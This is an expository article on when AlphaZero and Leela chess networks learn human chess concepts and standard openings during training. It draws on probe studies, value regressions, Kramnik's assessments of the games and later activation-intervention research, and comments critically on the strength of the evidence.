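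Opening variety also depends on how training games start. AlphaZero begins every game from the normal starting position, but Braun starts about half of the games after zero to eight random legal plies, with each number equally likely. Most of the rest begin from positions saved from earlier games, where the search had found a promising alternative that the program had not yet played. As a result, only about one game in eighteen starts from the normal position. A network trained this way sees a wide range of openings whatever its own preferences are, and gets much less practice at choosing a first move.

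Braun's system trained for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, while the 2017 AlphaZero run used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games alone. Training from twenty random seeds at Braun's pace would take 50 days on one such machine, so outside researchers could feasibly repeat the comparison with human history. Neither Leela record is such a repeat, and Braun's study is about playing strength. A proper repeat would need saved checkpoints from many seeds, games that start from the normal position, and a human sample that keeps individual players separate.

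## Chess concepts inside the network and Kramnik's reading of its games

AlphaZero adopts the standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. To find out what else changes in that period, McGrath and colleagues searched the network's internal activations for ideas that human players use.

### How the probes work

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. The "bishop pair" concept, for example, returns 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's scoring formula, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king.

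Each of the network's 20 layers (residual blocks) produces 16,384 activations for a position. A linear probe tries to predict the concept from a weighted sum of them. If $\mathbf{z}_n$ stands for the activations in position $n$ and $c_n$ for the concept's value there, training the probe means finding the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

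The first part is the average squared error. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a similar formula predicts a probability.

The probe is deliberately limited to a weighted sum. Concepts such as king safety can be calculated from the board, so a powerful probe could calculate them without AlphaZero's help, and its success would reveal little about the network. A weighted sum can do very little calculation, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of it.

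The researchers trained a separate probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested each probe on 30,000 others. The score for most concepts is $r^2$, the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. Since the positions and the procedure stay the same, any change in score between checkpoints must come from changes in the network.

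Three kinds of probe served as controls. Those on the raw input measured how well a weighted sum predicts a concept without the network, and those on the untrained network measured how much of the accuracy comes from the network's structure alone. Probes trained to predict random numbers scored zero everywhere, as expected.

### When the concepts appear

For many concepts, the scores stay low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise steeply through the early layers and level off around the tenth. The score for Stockfish's total evaluation starts to climb after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onward it exceeds 0.75 after ten layers, and it levels off at 128,000 steps. AlphaZero's training did not use Stockfish's formula, so this is strong evidence that the two systems detect many of the same features.

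In all twelve of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a difference in search explains this. Stockfish automatically searches deeper during an exchange of pieces, so its formula doesn't need to account for captures that are about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for the remaining captures.

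Some concepts do not follow the general pattern. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that the bishop pair becomes clearest only very late in training. Several pawn concepts score poorly or near zero at every stage. The preprint suggests that this is because there are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe that can use only a few activations may miss some of them.

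Information about threats and material becomes harder to detect in the later layers of well-trained networks. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum of activations. The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in the activations without specifying any concepts in advance, but most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. The human concepts therefore describe the first half of the network much better than the second.

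A second training run gave matching plots. The preprint numbers the two runs 3 and 1. If these numbers match the order in which it presents its opening results, these are two of the networks that differ on the Ruy Lopez. In that case, networks could develop the same concepts on much the same schedule and still come to prefer different openings.

### Which concepts affect the value

A probe can find a concept that has no influence on the network's output. To get closer to the output, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value $v$ from the concepts themselves:

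$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of concept values for a position, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. A concept with a large weight helps predict AlphaZero's assessment.

They first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns. Beginners learn these values as 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero's values settled close to these after 128,000 training steps.

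They then used six broader Stockfish concepts, rescaled so that their weights were comparable. In the untrained network, no weight differed clearly from zero. The weights for material and space were the first to differ, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights became substantial only from 32,000. The sixth concept, imbalance, which scores combinations of pieces, hardly mattered at any stage.

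The evidence for an early appearance is weaker for space than for material. In the preprint, space is a late concept with a fairly low weight, and material is first used at 16,000 steps. The two versions may use different thresholds, since the journal article counts any weight statistically distinguishable from zero. In both, material comes before king safety, threats and mobility.

### Piece value first, then openings

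From these results, McGrath and colleagues propose that the network first learns what the pieces are worth, then acquires basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and finally refines its openings over hundreds of thousands of training steps. They suggest that the burst comes when the network has the right concepts to recognize a good opening.

The network plausibly learns about material before openings because the first move has almost no effect on the result when both sides keep giving away pieces. Later blunders decide those games. Once the network can hold on to its pieces, the small advantage of 1. e4 over a weak move such as 1. f3 can begin to affect the results.

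The timing supports this part of the sequence. The network does most of its learning about material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and the openings begin to change at 25,000. The evidence for mobility is weaker. The researchers describe the network as gradually taking mobility into account over the same period, but they also report that mobility's weight rises substantially only from 32,000 steps, after the openings have started to change. The checkpoints they mention are also too far apart to settle the order, because a rise visible at 32,000 steps but not at 16,000 could have begun before or after 25,000.

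Even a perfect match in timing would show only a correlation between the network's concepts and its opening preferences. The study did not test whether altering a concept changed the openings. A general improvement in play could change both without either causing the other.

The change in openings could itself raise the probe scores. When AlphaZero adopts standard openings, its training games begin to resemble the human games used to test the probes, and the network may then represent such positions better.

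According to the preprint, a direct test would be difficult because changing a position to remove one concept usually changes others as well. Altering the activations instead could push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, where its output might mean little. A less invasive test would be to vary the training settings, for instance by replacing the game-generating networks more slowly, and check whether the concepts and the openings were delayed by the same amount. A difference in the delays would count against a close link, but the test would not prove that one causes the other.

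McGrath and colleagues compare the burst of opening knowledge to "phase transitions" in large language models, which can abruptly acquire the ability to pick up a pattern from earlier in a text and continue it. The learning curves have a similar shape, though this depends partly on the scale used. The burst looks sudden in a run of a million steps, but the network's total training more than doubles during it. The study does not show that the two kinds of change have a common mechanism.

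### What Kramnik saw in the games

Kramnik studied games from 100-game matches between each version of AlphaZero and a version with twice as much training. His assessment is useful because it doesn't rely on probes or Stockfish's formula.

The network at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 in all 100 games. Kramnik found that the weaker version understood material only crudely and went into exchanges that lost pieces. The stronger version had a solid grasp of material and exploited these mistakes.

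The 64,000-step network won 79 games against the 32,000-step one, drew 20 and lost 1. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety in unbalanced positions. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. He also considered the stronger version somewhat better in every respect.

The article reports that the version trained for 128,000 steps scored 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses against the 64,000-step version, which adds up to 80 games instead of 100. It does not explain the difference, but the 20 may be a misprint for 40. Kramnik noticed that the stronger version was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material. He saw less difference in positional play and endgames.

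Kramnik's account agrees well with the value regression. In both, material is in place by 32,000 steps and king safety gains importance afterwards. However, the account comes from one expert and one run, and any strong player would look at material and king safety first. McGrath and colleagues group his comments on king safety, attack and defence under mobility, although he does not use that term in the published assessment. He also does not discuss the openings there, even though the network adopted most of its standard openings between the first and third of these versions. His reading therefore supports the order in which the concepts appear, but it is not separate evidence that they caused the change in openings.

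### Do tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill before positional skill. Tactics are short sequences of forcing moves that win material or give checkmate, while positional play aims at advantages that may take many moves to matter.

The preprint suggests that the narrowing of the prior could explain this order. Each search has a fixed number of simulations, and an even prior spreads them over too many moves for the search to go deep. For example, 800 simulations can cover every line to a depth of roughly two plies with 26 candidate moves per position, but nearly five plies with four. Tomašev and colleagues found about 26 candidate moves for an even prior and about four for a trained one. A shallow search can find a tactic that wins a piece at once, but it is less able to judge a slow plan.

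To test the remark, Kramnik chose ten tactical openings, such as the Najdorf and the King's Indian, and ten positional ones, such as the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. Successive versions of AlphaZero played 100 games from each opening, at about one second per move. The table shows the results for the stronger version.

| Versions (training steps) | Openings | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gap |
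|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The stronger version scored slightly higher in tactical openings in both comparisons. The preprint calls this "circumstantial evidence" that tactical skill develops earlier or faster, but even that seems too strong. Counting draws as half a point, the stronger version scored 89.1% in tactical openings and 87.7% in the others in the first comparison, a gap that could easily be chance. The second gap, 70.6% against 67.0%, is harder to attribute to chance, although the games in each set start from only ten openings.

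Draws are a bigger problem because positional openings produce more of them, and draws pull a score toward 50% however much better one side plays. Without the draws, the pattern reverses. The 64,000-step version won about 20 games for each loss in tactical openings and about 64 in positional ones. For the 128,000-step version, the ratios were about 4 and 10. If positional skill developed second, one would also expect it to catch up later, but it never does in these results. Kramnik may still be right, but this experiment does little to support him.

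### Repeating the probes on open networks

AlphaZero's networks are not public, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used a family of Leela Chess Zero networks with almost the same design. They trained probes for eight concepts, plus a control with random labels, on 12 versions saved during training.

The results showed a "striking similarity" to AlphaZero's. The networks first learned to represent whether the side to move was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. The similarity makes it unlikely that the original findings came from a peculiarity of DeepMind's software.

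However, Hammersborg and Strümke did not examine openings, compare the networks with human history, or repeat the value regression. They also could not match Leela's versions to AlphaZero's training steps, so their study does not test whether concepts and openings change at the same time. Researchers could use the same saved networks for that test, since each has a prior for the starting position.

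### Later studies of chess networks

More recent work has gone beyond probes by altering a network's activations to see how its moves change. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a newer Leela network on difficult puzzles, replacing the activations for one square with those from a slightly different position. The effect was unusually large when a piece would land on that square two plies after the current move. In one layer, the average effect was enough to cut a 50% probability for the correct move to 13%. The network therefore uses information about future moves, which a probe alone could not have shown.

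Yet a network can find a good move and still not choose it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles in which the middle layers of the same Leela network favored the right move but the final output did not. Using Stockfish 8's concepts, they found that the last layers shifted toward safer play. When they adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The AlphaZero study lacked this kind of experiment, though this one concerns puzzles and a fully trained network. The results also show why a high probe score at 32,000 steps can't establish that a concept determined the choice of opening.

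Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested whether probes detect general ideas or familiar arrangements of pieces. They trained probes on standard positions and tested them on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorized openings useless. For knight outposts (well-protected squares deep in the opponent's half), accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns.

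That conclusion is stronger than the results allow. With the most accurate method, the drop ranged from 4 to 11 percentage points across six concepts, and accuracy stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. The probes had also been trained only on standard positions, which may explain some of the drop. The network also differs from AlphaZero because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of self-play. Still, AlphaZero's probes used positions from ordinary human games. Testing them on Chess960 would help show whether their scores rose at 32,000 steps because the network had learned general concepts or because it had become familiar with standard opening positions.

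In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues break Leela's calculations into small components and intervene on them to trace how the network arrives at a tactical move. Their method does not need a list of human concepts, which is an advantage for the later layers that the 2022 probes could not explain.

AlphaZero may also have learned ideas that no such list contains. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for them by comparing the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines. They searched for directions in the network's activations that separated the two, and kept those that helped teach a weaker network and fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

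They then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on puzzles based on these concepts. Together, the players matched AlphaZero's choice on 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its solutions, they matched it on 24 of 51 new ones. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because there was no control group and the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. If the ideas are new, AlphaZero may have learned things during its long period of refinement that probes for human concepts would miss.

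The teaching method could also help test the proposed learning sequence. Schut and colleagues trained an AlphaZero checkpoint from 16,000 training steps on example positions for a single concept, and it improved on new positions of the same kind. Researchers with access to the system could teach such a checkpoint about material, using positions from late in the game, and then resume self-play. If it adopted 1. e4 and 1. d4 earlier than an untaught copy, that would be direct evidence that learning piece values leads to learning openings.
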